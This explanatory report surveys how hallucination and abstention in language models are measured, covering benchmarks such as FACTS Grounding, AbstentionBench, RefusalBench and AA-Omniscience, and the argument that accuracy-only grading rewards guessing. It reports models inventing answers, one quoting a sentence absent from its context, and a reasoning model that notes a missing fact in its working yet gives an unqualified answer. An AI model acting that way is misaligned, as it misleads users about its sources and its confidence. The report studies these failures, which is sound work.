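Suppose the owner now asks whether Bella can take prednisone with her arthritis tablets. The note does not mention arthritis tablets, so the question is unanswerable from it. The model would be faithful if it replied either "I don't know" or "The note does not mention arthritis tablets".

An entailment scorer may mark down replies such as "I don't know" even when the source document doesn't contain the answer. Documents rarely list what they leave out, so no sentence in the source implies the reply. A question-based scorer builds its questions from names or key phrases in the reply, and "I don't know" has none, so it can't be scored. A claim-based scorer finds zero supported claims out of zero, so its score is undefined.

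*FActScore* averages only over the prompts that a model responds to, which avoids dividing by zero. Suppose a model writes ten biographies and scores 0.9 on five well-known people and 0.5 on five obscure ones, for an average of 0.7. If it declines the obscure five, its score rises to 0.9. Declining them may be good behaviour, but a model that declined nine requests and wrote one flawless biography would score 1.0. *FActScore* warns that frequent abstention can raise the score without being desirable.

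F1@K has the opposite problem. An abstention contains no supported claims, so its recall and score are both zero, as they are for a complete invention. Neither measure distinguishes correct abstentions from false ones.

A judge that looks only for unsupported claims would pass an empty reply, so Google DeepMind's *FACTS Grounding* (2024) checks eligibility first. A correct response fails if it does not properly address the request. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a request for the main reasons why a company's revenue fell, answered with "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue." The document supports that sentence, but it doesn't give any of the reasons requested.

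The eligibility check could wrongly reject a correct "The document does not say", because in the original version the judges see the request, the response and a baseline response for comparison, but not the document. Jacovi and colleagues also tried including the document, but the verdicts then agreed less with human labels. One request in the test is "which famous economists are mentioned?" The response "The document mentions none" is correct if the document names no famous economists, but evasive if it names five. The judge must distinguish these cases without seeing the document, though a good baseline response may give it a clue.

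The second phase could fail a correct abstention. For two of the three original judges, the chosen prompt allows the label "supported" only when an excerpt fully entails the sentence. No excerpt can show that something is missing from the whole document, so a judge that followed the instruction strictly would have to label the abstention "unsupported", and the response would fail. The response might pass if the judge treated the sentence as a disclaimer, which the prompt exempts from needing support.

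FACTS Grounding can therefore penalise a correct abstention, but it probably does so rarely. People wrote the requests to be answerable from the documents, so most replies of "The document does not say" would be wrong and should fail. In the original version, a response was also disqualified only if all three judges found it ineligible, and disqualification lowered models' scores by only 1 to 5 percentage points. Because the test contains few unanswerable requests, if any, a model could do well on it and still invent answers when a document lacks them.

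Researchers can score an abstention as correct only if they know in advance that the question is unanswerable. The paired contexts in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* and tests such as SQuAD 2.0 provide that label.

### How well do the scorers agree with people?

The early scorers were useful but made many mistakes. Wang and colleagues found that QAGS correlated with human judgements much better than other automatic measures of the time. Laban and colleagues reported a balanced accuracy of 74.4% on six datasets of summaries. Balanced accuracy is the average of the percentages of consistent and inconsistent summaries that a scorer identifies correctly, so guessing gives 50%.

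The FACTS judges are more recent, but they are not much more dependable. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, chose new judges for version 2 of FACTS Grounding by comparing candidates with human ratings of 320 responses. They selected Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, using a revised prompt. Their published precision and recall imply that people had judged 252 responses grounded and 68 ungrounded, and they also allow the judges' errors to be counted:

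| Judge | Ungrounded responses caught (of 68) | Grounded responses wrongly failed (of 252) | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, new prompt | 33 | 42 | 76% | 65 |
| GPT-5, new prompt | 46 | 69 | 72% | 65 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, old prompt | 10 | 3 | 81% | 57 |
| A judge that passes everything | 0 | 0 | 79% | 44 |

Accuracy is misleading here because most of the responses were grounded. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the most accurate judge in the comparison but missed 58 of the 68 ungrounded responses. Macro-F1 averages the F1 for grounded responses and the F1 for ungrounded ones, so a judge can't score well by labeling nearly every response grounded. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed about half of the ungrounded responses. GPT-5 caught about two-thirds of them but wrongly labeled more than a quarter of the grounded ones ungrounded.

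For the original version, Jacovi and colleagues reported macro-F1 scores of about 70 to 71 for their chosen judges. The new judges scored 65 on a different test set, so the lower score does not show that they are worse. On the newer set, the three older judge models scored between 53 and 60 with the original prompt.

The eligibility judges agreed with people even less. Jacovi and colleagues tested them on a separate set of 450 responses, and the chosen prompts scored a macro-F1 of 55 to 61.

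Human labels are also imperfect. FaithBench's annotators often disagreed about borderline summaries, so some of a scorer's apparent errors may be cases that people would dispute. People probably agree more often on ordinary text than on FaithBench's difficult cases.

### What do the FACTS scores show?

Google DeepMind's *Evals* page lists version 2 as the replacement for the original FACTS Grounding. It is one of four parts of a wider suite, alongside tests of answering from memory, using web search and describing images. Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025) gives results for 15 models in December 2025, so it covers no model released in 2026. Cheng and colleagues report the same results with margins of error. For grounding, these were between 2 and 3.3 points. The table shows a selection:

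| Model | Grounding score | Average of the four parts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 62.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% | 50.4% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 61.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 68.8% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0% | 49.4% |
| o3 | 36.2% | 52.0% |
| o4 mini | 29.3% | 37.6% |

Newer models did not always do better at grounding. Gemini 3 Pro had the best average but scored about five points below Gemini 2.5 Pro on grounding, and GPT-5.1 scored almost 20 points below GPT-5. The average is a poor guide to faithfulness because three of its four parts test other skills. The main scores for memory and search also give an abstention no more credit than a wrong answer. GPT-5 mini declined 67.6% of the memory questions and got about half of the rest right, so it scored only 16.0%.

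Google built the test, and its models took three of the top four places on grounding. The two judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, finished second and third. In the original version, Jacovi and colleagues found that judges rated their own model's responses 3.23% higher on average than those of other models. That preference is too small to explain the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and o4 mini, but it could change the order of models only a few points apart. The choice of judge has a larger effect on the level of the scores. On the private half of the original test, Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 80% with Gemini 1.5 Pro as judge and 63% with GPT-4o, before any disqualifications.

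Google DeepMind's later model cards give less detail. *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite* reports a score of 40.6% on the whole FACTS suite but no separate grounding score, and Google computed the results for all the models in that comparison itself. The July 2026 cards, *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* and *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, include no FACTS results. According to a second-hand report in The Aggregate Digest, a newsletter, in March 2026, GPT-5.2 led the grounding leaderboard on Kaggle, the Google-owned site that runs the test, with 76.17%, only two points above Gemini 2.5 Pro's December score.

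## How often do models answer the unanswerable, and do size and reasoning help?

Nearly all the requests in FACTS Grounding are answerable. The broadest test of unanswerable questions is AbstentionBench, for which Kirichenko and colleagues ran 20 models on more than 35,000 questions from 20 datasets in 2025. Averaged across the datasets, even the best model gave a definite answer to about three in ten of the unanswerable questions. The commercial models in the test (GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro) all have successors now, so the figures describe an older generation.

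### Twenty datasets and one judge

Kirichenko and colleagues started from 82 existing datasets and kept those in which abstaining was the right reply to at least some questions. They included SQuAD 2.0, MuSiQue and the Known-Unknown Questions, but excluded the short-context version of Natural Questions because many of its questions could be answered without the context.

They also made three datasets from maths and science tests. They took problems that set out some facts before asking a question, and paired each one with a copy that omits everything before the question. One copy reads, in full, "How many bolts in total does it take?"

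A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged whether each reply was an abstention. Its instructions define abstention broadly, to include saying "I don't know", correcting a false premise, asking for clarification, laying out several views, or giving an approximate answer with a warning that it may be out of date. On replies that people had labelled, the judge found 83% of the abstentions, and 86% of the replies it called abstentions really were. The judge is also given a label for whether the model ought to have abstained. Its instructions include a warning that the label may be wrong, but the label could still bias the judge towards the expected verdict and make the models look better than they are.

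The main score is recall. Precision was close to 100% for most models on most datasets, so false abstentions were rare. The table gives averages for ten of the models. The number in a model's name is its size in billions of weights.

| Model | Recall on unanswerable questions | Accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 71% | 75% |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 75% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 68% | 74% |
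| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 67% | 77% |
| o1 | 66% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66% | 78% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66% | 70% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64% | 74% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B | 46% | 81% |
| s1.1 32B | 43% | 80% |

Recall varied widely around these averages, from nearly perfect on one set of questions about unknowable facts to close to zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions from which the researchers had removed all the patient's details.

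Kirichenko and colleagues give exact figures by kind of question for only one model, Llama 3.1 8B:

| Kind of question | Recall |
|---|---|
| Stale | 95% |
| Unclear what the user means | 82% |
| Answer unknown to anyone | 79% |
| Subjective | 73% |
| Context lacks a needed detail | 69% |
| False premise | 53% |

Qwen 2.5 32B, the best model overall, also had the most trouble with missing details, false premises and subjective questions. This may be because the wording of some of the other kinds shows that they are unanswerable. The year alone is enough to show that nobody knows which country will host the 2050 Olympics, but spotting the false premise in "When did George Orwell write *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer*?" requires knowing who wrote the book.

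A missing detail can also lead a model to misreport its source. In one item, the whole context was "The college counselor was giving advice to Betty and James", and the question was which of them wanted to major in a science or technology subject. OLMo 7B, one of the weaker models, named Betty. It then quoted a sentence about her plan to study computer science as if it were part of the text.

### When the answer is missing from the supplied text

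Some tests focus on cases like Betty's, where the model is given a text that isn't good enough to answer from. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) started with 100 questions from Natural Questions that all the leading models it tested could answer correctly from a passage. Language models then introduced a flaw into the question or the passage, following one of 176 sets of instructions. For example, some remove a necessary fact, and others make the passage contradict itself.

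Each type of damage comes in three strengths. At the lowest, the text is slightly confusing but the model should still answer, while at the other two it should abstain. An altered item went into the test only if every checking model approved it, and a human expert then accepted 93.1% of a sample of 180. The test has 1,600 items with one passage each. A second test has 1,506 items with several documents each, and the expert accepted 88.3% of a sample of its items.

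The test requires a model to answer the question or give a code for the reason it can't. An abstention with the wrong code scores nothing. Claude 4 Sonnet did best on single passages, with 73.0% of its abstentions right by this standard, but only 36.1% were right with several documents. DeepSeek-R1 did best on several documents, with 47.4%. Newer models have replaced both.

DeepSeek-R1 abstained on some of the other 52.6% but gave the wrong code, so that figure overstates how often it invented an answer. GPT-4o answered only 4.3% of the unanswerable single-passage items, yet its accuracy at naming the reason was 54.1%. It also declined more than 60% of the items it should have answered. Models that answered fewer unanswerable questions generally declined more answerable ones, with a correlation of −0.78.

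Some of the codes marked wrong are also debatable. If a passage gives two people's salaries and the question asks for their city's average income, the expected code is for a mismatch in the level of detail. A model that answered "missing information" would be marked wrong, though many readers would accept that answer. Models chose "missing information" for a quarter of all items, which helps explain why it was the easiest kind of damage for them to label correctly.

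GPT-4o's 4.3% is far below its result on AbstentionBench, where it answered about 31% of the unanswerable questions. The two tests used different items and different instructions. Muhamed and colleagues gave the model a list of reasons for not answering, which made it clear that it could decline. Kirichenko and colleagues normally gave no such hint. When they added standing instructions that described when to abstain, recall rose for both ordinary and reasoning models, with little loss of precision.

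Instructions also made a large difference in tests of whole retrieval systems. In retrieval-augmented generation, a program searches a collection of documents and passes what it finds to a language model, which writes the answer. Peng, Choubey and colleagues (2024), in *Unanswerability Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, built a method for writing unanswerable requests to suit any particular collection. To produce a question that the collection doesn't answer, their program:

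1. picks out key phrases from the collection;
2. finds recent news articles about them;
3. writes a question and answer from an article;
4. checks that none of the most relevant passages in the collection contains the answer.

The method also generates five other kinds of request, including nonsense, requests with a false premise, requests for a picture from a text-only system, and harmful requests. Because of the harmful requests, the results include some refusals on safety grounds.

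Peng and colleagues report an "unanswered ratio", the share of requests the system rejected, and an "acceptable ratio", the share of replies suitable for the kind of request. For example, asking for more detail is acceptable if the request was vague, but not if the user wanted a picture. The best of three prompts improved performance on unanswerable requests by about 80% and hardly affected the correctness of answers to ordinary questions. Replacing GPT-4o with Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved the acceptable ratio by 10.4%, though both models are now old. No combination of search components was best for all four collections, so a company would have to test its own system on its own documents.

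#### Deleting one line of a puzzle

When everything but the question is deleted, as in the bolts example, it is obvious that information is missing. *Load-Bearing Context* (Majmudar and Filatova, 2026) makes less obvious deletions in 53 puzzles from the United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad. Each puzzle gives an average of 16 sentences in an unfamiliar language with their English translations. The solver works out the rules from these examples and then translates new sentences. In a puzzle about Pali, the word *hoti* ("is") appears in only one example, so deleting that example removes a word needed for two of the questions.

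Majmudar and Filatova find the most damaging example by counting. They define a Question Damage Score for each example j:

D_Q(j) = the number of questions that need a word found in example j and in no other example

A question "needs" a word if the word appears in the question or its official answer. The Pali example scores 2. Deleting the highest-scoring example from each puzzle gives a matched pair like those in MuSiQue. This deletion damaged at least one question in 46 of the 53 puzzles. The other seven had enough repetition that deleting any one example damaged no questions. For comparison, Majmudar and Filatova also made a version of each puzzle with a random example deleted.

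Three models were told to use only the examples and to write "N/A" for any question they couldn't answer. The table shows the number of altered puzzles on which a model abstained or produced no output.

| Model | Altered puzzles with an abstention (of 106) | Of these, puzzles the model had answered before the deletion |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30 | 21 |

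Only the last column can reflect the deletion. Claude abstained 21 times there, 11 after targeted deletions and 10 after random ones. If it had been detecting the missing words, far more of the abstentions should have followed targeted deletions. Newer versions of all three models have appeared since.

The test probably overstates how often a model should have abstained. A solver might rebuild a missing word from parts that appear in other examples, but the scoring doesn't account for this because it compares only whole words. Majmudar and Filatova showed the models the original and altered versions of each puzzle, along with the answer key, and asked whether the altered version was still solvable. Gemini judged 33 of the 46 altered puzzles unsolvable, Claude 28 and GPT-5.4 23.

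On 21 of the 53 puzzles, Gemini scored at least as well on a version it had itself judged unsolvable as on the original. On a Cherokee puzzle, its score rose from 70% to 90% after an example was removed. Each model tried each version only once, so some of these improvements could be luck. The puzzles and their answers are also public, so a model may have seen them in training. A translation recalled from training would be correct but not faithful to the examples.

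#### Images

Models do no better when the missing evidence is in a picture. Madhusudhan and colleagues made exam-style science questions unanswerable by cropping, masking or blurring the images in some and changing the wording of others. With an ordinary prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 abstained on 1.2% of them, Qwen 2.5-VL on 4.0% and GPT-5 on 4.9%, though all three models now have successors. A prompt that spelled out consequences for wrong answers raised these rates to 41.7%, 18.2% and 37.2%, but lowered accuracy on the answerable questions by between 1 and 6.5 points.

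### Do larger models abstain more?

Kirichenko and colleagues concluded that model size has almost no effect on how often models abstain. Their main evidence is that the Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion weights abstained on 66%, 64% and 68% of unanswerable questions, respectively.

But in their own results, size mattered a good deal for the Tülu 3 family, which consists of Llama 3.1 models with different, openly documented post-training. The finished 8B and 70B versions abstained on 51% and 66% of unanswerable questions, respectively.

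The Llama and Tülu 8B models started from the same pretrained model, but after post-training, Llama abstained 15 points more often than Tülu. That gap is as large as the one between the two sizes of Tülu, so post-training can matter as much as a nearly ninefold difference in size. The comparison is imperfect because Tülu's training data included examples closely related to one of the test's datasets, but that should have helped Tülu.

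*RefusalBench* also reports mixed results for size, although it concludes in its abstract that scale does not improve performance. Llama 3.1 70B had 3.1 times the refusal accuracy of the 8B model. In the OLMo 2 family, accuracy rose steadily from 5.1% at 1 billion weights to 19.3% at 32 billion. Qwen 1.5 stayed below 17% at every size up to 72 billion. Models scored only when they gave the right reason for refusing, so part of the larger models' improvement may be in identifying reasons rather than in abstaining. Muhamed and colleagues also found that training on people's preferences raised OLMo 2's refusal accuracy at every size, compared with fine-tuning on examples alone.

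Increasing model size helped in some families and made no difference in others, and it did not come close to solving the problem in any of them. All of these are older open models.

### Does reasoning help?

A reasoning model writes out its working, sometimes thousands of words, before it gives a final answer. Kirichenko and colleagues tested whether this helps a model detect that a problem is missing a number. They compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models that developers had built them from.

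| Ordinary model → reasoning model | Recall on unanswerable questions | Accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B → DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B | 66% → 46% | 78% → 81% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B → s1.1 32B | 71% → 43% | 75% → 80% |

Both reasoning models were more accurate but abstained much less. In the table, their abstention recall fell by 20 and 28 percentage points, so the average drop of 24% that the paper reports is also in percentage points. The relative drops were 30% and 39%, or about 35% on average. Unsupported answers rose from 34% to 54% of unanswerable questions in the first pair and from 29% to 57% in the second.

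For example, s1.1's final answer to the bolts question was 1,000,000. Its reasoning was based on the assumption that an earlier conversation had been about the Golden Gate Bridge, but no such conversation had taken place.

Another question is how fast the top of a ladder is sliding down a wall when it is 3 metres above the ground. The facts needed to work this out had been deleted. In its working, s1.1 wrote several times that the problem didn't give the ladder's length. It tried 5 metres and then 6, wrote that it was going in circles and that option B might be correct, and then gave B as its final answer without mentioning the missing length.

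Kirichenko and colleagues also let the judge read the models' working as well as their final answers. Recall for abstention rose, which means that the models had often expressed doubt in their working and then left it out of the answer. But precision fell, especially for s1.1, which was trained to write "Wait" and criticise its own steps, and which also doubts itself on answerable questions. Counting every doubt in the working as an abstention would therefore produce many false abstentions. This test covers only what the models write, so it leaves open whether there are better signs of missing information inside them.

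When Kirichenko and colleagues raised the limit on s1.1's reasoning from 512 to 4,096 tokens, its accuracy improved, but its abstention recall fell on one set of unanswerable maths problems and did not improve on another.

The 24-point figure is limited evidence, however, because it comes from only two models, one of which is a distillation, meaning that it learned to imitate a larger reasoning model. OpenAI's o1, also a reasoning model, averaged 66%, the same as Llama 3.3 70B. More reasoning didn't make o1 steadily worse either. On a set of difficult science questions, it abstained on 63% of the unanswerable ones at low effort, 78% at medium and 60% at high. The researchers had no version of o1 without reasoning training for comparison, so its results can't show how that training affected it.

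The procedure may also have made s1.1 more likely to answer. Kirichenko and colleagues added the words "Final Answer:" after its reasoning to better control where the answer began. Those words prompt the model to answer, and the ordinary model didn't receive them.

*RefusalBench* found that allowing Claude 4 Sonnet up to 4,096 tokens of extra reasoning improved its refusal accuracy by less than one point. This is a narrower test because it compares one model at different reasoning settings, with its training unchanged.

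A later experiment suggests that a model can learn to reason without losing the ability to abstain. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, by reinforcement learning on maths problems alone. They gave partial credit for "I don't know", which the usual scheme does not. They also added an instruction to each problem about how cautious to be, and gave more credit for abstaining when the instruction was more cautious.

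They then ran the trained model on AbstentionBench, which is mostly not about maths. Its average F1 was 0.472 with one of the less cautious instructions and 0.677 with the most cautious. An ordinary instruction-following model of the same size and family scored 0.590, so the reasoning model could be worse or better than the ordinary one, depending on the instruction. This makes it less likely that reasoning itself stops a model abstaining, and more likely that the usual rewards do. But this is one small model, and its F1 scores can't be compared with the recall figures above.

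### Are hard questions the same test?

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 6,000 hard questions on 42 topics, collected from academic and industry sources. The questions all have answers on record, so a wrong reply reflects a gap in the model's knowledge. Many comparisons of new models quote the benchmark's "hallucination rate", but it doesn't measure how often models answer unanswerable questions.

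The test's main score, the Omniscience Index, adds a point for a right answer, takes one away for a wrong answer and ignores abstentions:

Index = 100 × (right answers − wrong answers) / all questions

It runs from −100 to 100, and a model with as many wrong answers as right ones scores 0. The hallucination rate leaves out the questions that the model got right:

Hallucination rate = wrong answers / (all questions − right answers)

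*Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, a news article, misstates the second formula as wrong answers divided by all answers. It also reports that Gemini 3 Pro had an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%, which by that definition would add up to 142% of its answers. The figures are consistent under the formula above. Out of every 100 questions, the model got 54 right, gave wrong answers to about 40 (88% of the remaining 46), and declined about 6. Subtracting 40 from 54 gives an index of 14, which differs from the published 13 only because of rounding.

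A model can therefore answer more questions correctly than other models and still have a very high hallucination rate, because the rate depends only on how it responds to questions it can't answer correctly. The table compares Gemini 3 Pro with two hypothetical models.

| Out of 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54 | 40 | 6 | 88% | 13 (as published) |
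| A cautious model | 35 | 20 | 45 | 31% | 15 |
| A well-informed guesser | 74 | 20 | 6 | 77% | 54 |

The two invented models give the same number of wrong answers, but one has more than twice the other's hallucination rate. Someone who only wants to know how often a model will mislead them should look at wrong answers as a share of all questions.

The published rankings show the same split. When the test came out, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis (2025) said that Anthropic's models scored high on the index because of their low hallucination rates, and that OpenAI's and xAI's models did so mainly because of their accuracy. Gemini 3 Pro then took first place because of its accuracy. Only four of the 40 models tested by then scored above zero, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. In a later set of results from Artificial Analysis, GPT-5.5 had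 the highest accuracy, 57%, and Grok 4.20 had the lowest hallucination rate, 17%.

A model that knows very little can also have a low rate. In another set, Artificial Analysis lists the tiny model MiniCPM5-1B first, with a rate of 1%. That means it declined to answer about 99 of every 100 questions it didn't get right.

Artificial Analysis has since moved to version 1.1 of the test, which also counts toward the company's overall model ranking, the Intelligence Index. According to Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index*, accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of version 5.0 of that ranking, and how often a model avoids inventing an answer it doesn't know makes up 5%. If the index applies these weights directly to the percentage scores, Gemini 3 Pro's original results would earn about 6 of 15 possible points, and a model that declined every question would earn 5.

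Size probably helps on this test. Grok 4 had the highest accuracy when the test launched, and Artificial Analysis suggested this might be because of its size, which Elon Musk had put at 3 trillion parameters. A larger model can store more facts, so it can answer more of the questions. But stored facts can't supply information missing from a question, such as a dog's weight when its owner hasn't given it.

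## Why does training teach models to guess?

In May 2025, researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for the birthday of the computer scientist Adam Kalai, and told it to reply only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, begin *Why Language Models Hallucinate* with this example. They revised the paper for *Nature* under the title *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026).

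"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that pretraining leads a model to produce plausible falsehoods even if every sentence it learns from is true. It argues that later training could correct this, but that developers judge models by tests on which a guess scores at least as well as "I don't know".

### Generating text and judging it

Kalai and colleagues show that any language model can also be used to judge whether a given text is valid, and that a model that rarely makes errors when generating text must be a fairly good judge. A pretrained model will therefore make errors when it generates the kinds of statements that nobody could judge reliably.

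The proof uses these quantities:

- V is the set of valid texts and E is the set of plausible but wrong ones. |V| and |E| are the numbers of texts in each.
- p is the distribution that the training text comes from, which contains no errors. p̂ is the model's own distribution.
- err is the probability that a text generated by the model is wrong.
- err_iiv is the judge's error rate on an "Is it valid?" test. Half of the test comes from p and half consists of wrong texts picked at random. The judge accepts a text if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|.
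- δ is the difference between the total probability that p̂ gives to the accepted texts and the total that p gives to them.

The bound is:

err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The judge can make two kinds of mistake. One is accepting a wrong text, which happens only when the model generates that text with a probability above 1/|E|. That text makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, so each such mistake adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.

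The judge may also reject valid texts. Suppose the rejected valid texts have a total probability of 40% under p, which makes them 20% of the test. The model must then give all the rejected texts, valid and wrong, a total probability within δ of 40%. Each rejected valid text gets at most 1/|E|, so together they get at most |V|/|E|. The rest goes to wrong texts, which again adds about twice as much to err as to err_iiv.

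For a concrete case, take a woman named Ruth whose birthday is missing from the training sample. The plausible texts are "Ruth was born on" followed by each of 365 dates, and the model gives each a probability of 1/365. This is below the threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects every date, including the right one. The right date makes up half the test, so err_iiv is 1/2. No text is above the threshold, so δ is 0. The bound then gives:

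err ≥ 2 × 1/2 − 1/364 − 0 ≈ 99.7%

The model's actual error rate is 364/365, also about 99.7%.

A model that always wrote "I don't know when Ruth was born" would make no errors. Its δ is 1 because it gives all its probability to a sentence that p never produces in this example, so it is consistent with the bound. A model can therefore avoid errors on facts it has not seen, but only by departing from the distribution it was trained to match.

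Pretraining works against such a departure because it lowers a loss that is high when the model gives the training text a low probability. If the model gave the accepted texts too much or too little total probability, scaling all their probabilities down or up would reduce the loss. Training therefore tends to make δ small, which is a weak form of calibration.

Adding examples of "I don't know" to the training text does not solve the problem. The model learns to abstain as often as the writers of that text did, but writers can know facts that the model doesn't. Someone writing an obituary, for example, usually knows the person's birthday.

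### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and colleagues estimate how many facts are missing from the training text using a method due to Alan Turing. The share of items that appear exactly once in a sample is roughly the chance that the next item will be new. If 20% of the birthday mentions in the training text are the only mention of that person's birthday, then about 20% of similar questions will be about people whose birthday never appears. The model can only guess at those, and almost every guess will be wrong, so Kalai and colleagues expect a pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthday questions wrong.

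The model could have memorised the birthdays of the people mentioned once, so its errors need not be about them. Their number only provides an estimate of how many other people are missing from the training data.

The full bound, which holds with at least 99% probability, is:

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here sr is the share of training examples that give the only answer to their question in the training data, N is the number of training examples, and min|E_c| is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. The term with N matters unless the sample is very large. If sr is 20% and δ is 0, the guaranteed minimum error rate is about 18% with 100 million examples, but only about 8% with a million. The 20% figure therefore holds approximately, and only for very large samples. It also assumes that users' questions follow the same distribution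 as the training text.

The theory fits the fact that models rarely get capital cities wrong, since the training text names each of them many times. It explains less well why models often invent book and article references, since most publications appear in several places, such as catalogues and authors' web pages. Kalai and colleagues attribute these errors to a poor model rather than to rare facts, because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. This is consistent with the bound, which is only a minimum, but counting rare facts would not predict every kind of error.

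### How grading rewards a guess

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". An answer with probability q of being right is worth q points on average, so guessing never has a lower expected score than abstaining. For example, a random guess at someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, which gives it a higher expected score than "I don't know".

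Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks, including tests of science, programming and mathematics. Nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies out of 10. Under its instructions, "I don't know" might get 3 or 4 for being unhelpful, while a fair answer with some hallucinations gets 5 or 6.

Their remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t), where t is the confidence that the examiner wants before a model answers. Answering is worthwhile if:

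q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t) > 0

Multiplying by (1 − t) gives q(1 − t) > (1 − q)t. The qt terms cancel, leaving q > t. So answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above t. The table shows how this affects a guess with a 60% chance of being right.

| Required confidence t | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score of a 60% guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.6 |
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.2 |
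| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 |

Exams for people have long used penalties for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues add that each question given to a model should state the penalty, which they call an open rubric. A hidden penalty favors cautious models if it is large and bold ones if it is small. If the question states the penalty, the same model can do well in both cases by adjusting how often it abstains. They want developers to state penalties in the main benchmarks, because they expect a separate hallucination test to have little influence when many other tests reward guessing.

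### What happened on SimpleQA

OpenAI's own models show how accuracy can hide a large difference in behaviour. Kalai and colleagues compared two of them on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

By accuracy, o4-mini is slightly better, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers.

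In a rerun for the *Nature* paper, GPT-5-mini got 16.0% of the questions right and 20.8% wrong. When told to make its best guess, it got 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong. Its share of right answers was then slightly higher than o4-mini's with the same instruction. GPT-5-mini answered about another 62% of the questions, but its accuracy rose by only 5.8 points. If its other answers stayed much the same, fewer than one in ten of the extra answers were right, so most of its abstentions had been sensible.

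Kalai and colleagues also tested four larger models with a simple check against hallucination. The model answers a question twice, then judges whether the two answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer; otherwise, it abstains. The table shows the results when the questions did not mention scoring. The error rates are calculated from the published scores, so they may be off by a point because of rounding.

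| Model | Right | Wrong | Right with the check | Wrong with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed between a third and two-thirds of the errors, but it lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer competing on accuracy would have a reason not to use it. When the questions stated the scoring rule, the check improved the average score of all four models at every penalty.

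This last result is weaker than it seems. When wrong answers carried no penalty, the researchers replaced the check with a different procedure, in which the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining. The original check also helped under a hidden penalty of 1 point, raising GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28. The experiment therefore supports penalising errors more strongly than it supports announcing the penalty.

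Stating the rule in the question did help, though. Without the check, it raised Grok 4's score under a 1-point penalty from 0.02 to 0.22. All four models abstained more often as the penalty rose, but without the check they still scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 points, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question. All four models now have successors.

None of these models was trained under the new rules, so the experiment shows which behaviour a test rewards, but not whether developers who changed their tests would produce models that guess less.

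### Evidence from particular stages of training

Other researchers have studied individual stages of post-training, such as fine-tuning on example answers. If the model does not already know the fact in an example, the example may teach it to state things it has no basis for.

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this on Google's PaLM 2-S. They asked the model each factual question 170 times and called the fact unknown if it never answered correctly. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested each copy on other questions.

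The models learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. When half the training facts were unknown, accuracy on the test questions was 43.0% at the best stopping point, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, and 38.8% after 50 passes, when the model had learned all the examples. Training on unknown facts alone did far more damage. Accuracy on questions the original model had reliably answered correctly fell from 95.6% at the best stopping point to 55.8% after 50 passes.

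Gekhman and colleagues summarised the effect with a straight line:

Accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (share of examples known and learned) − 8.3 × (share unknown and learned)

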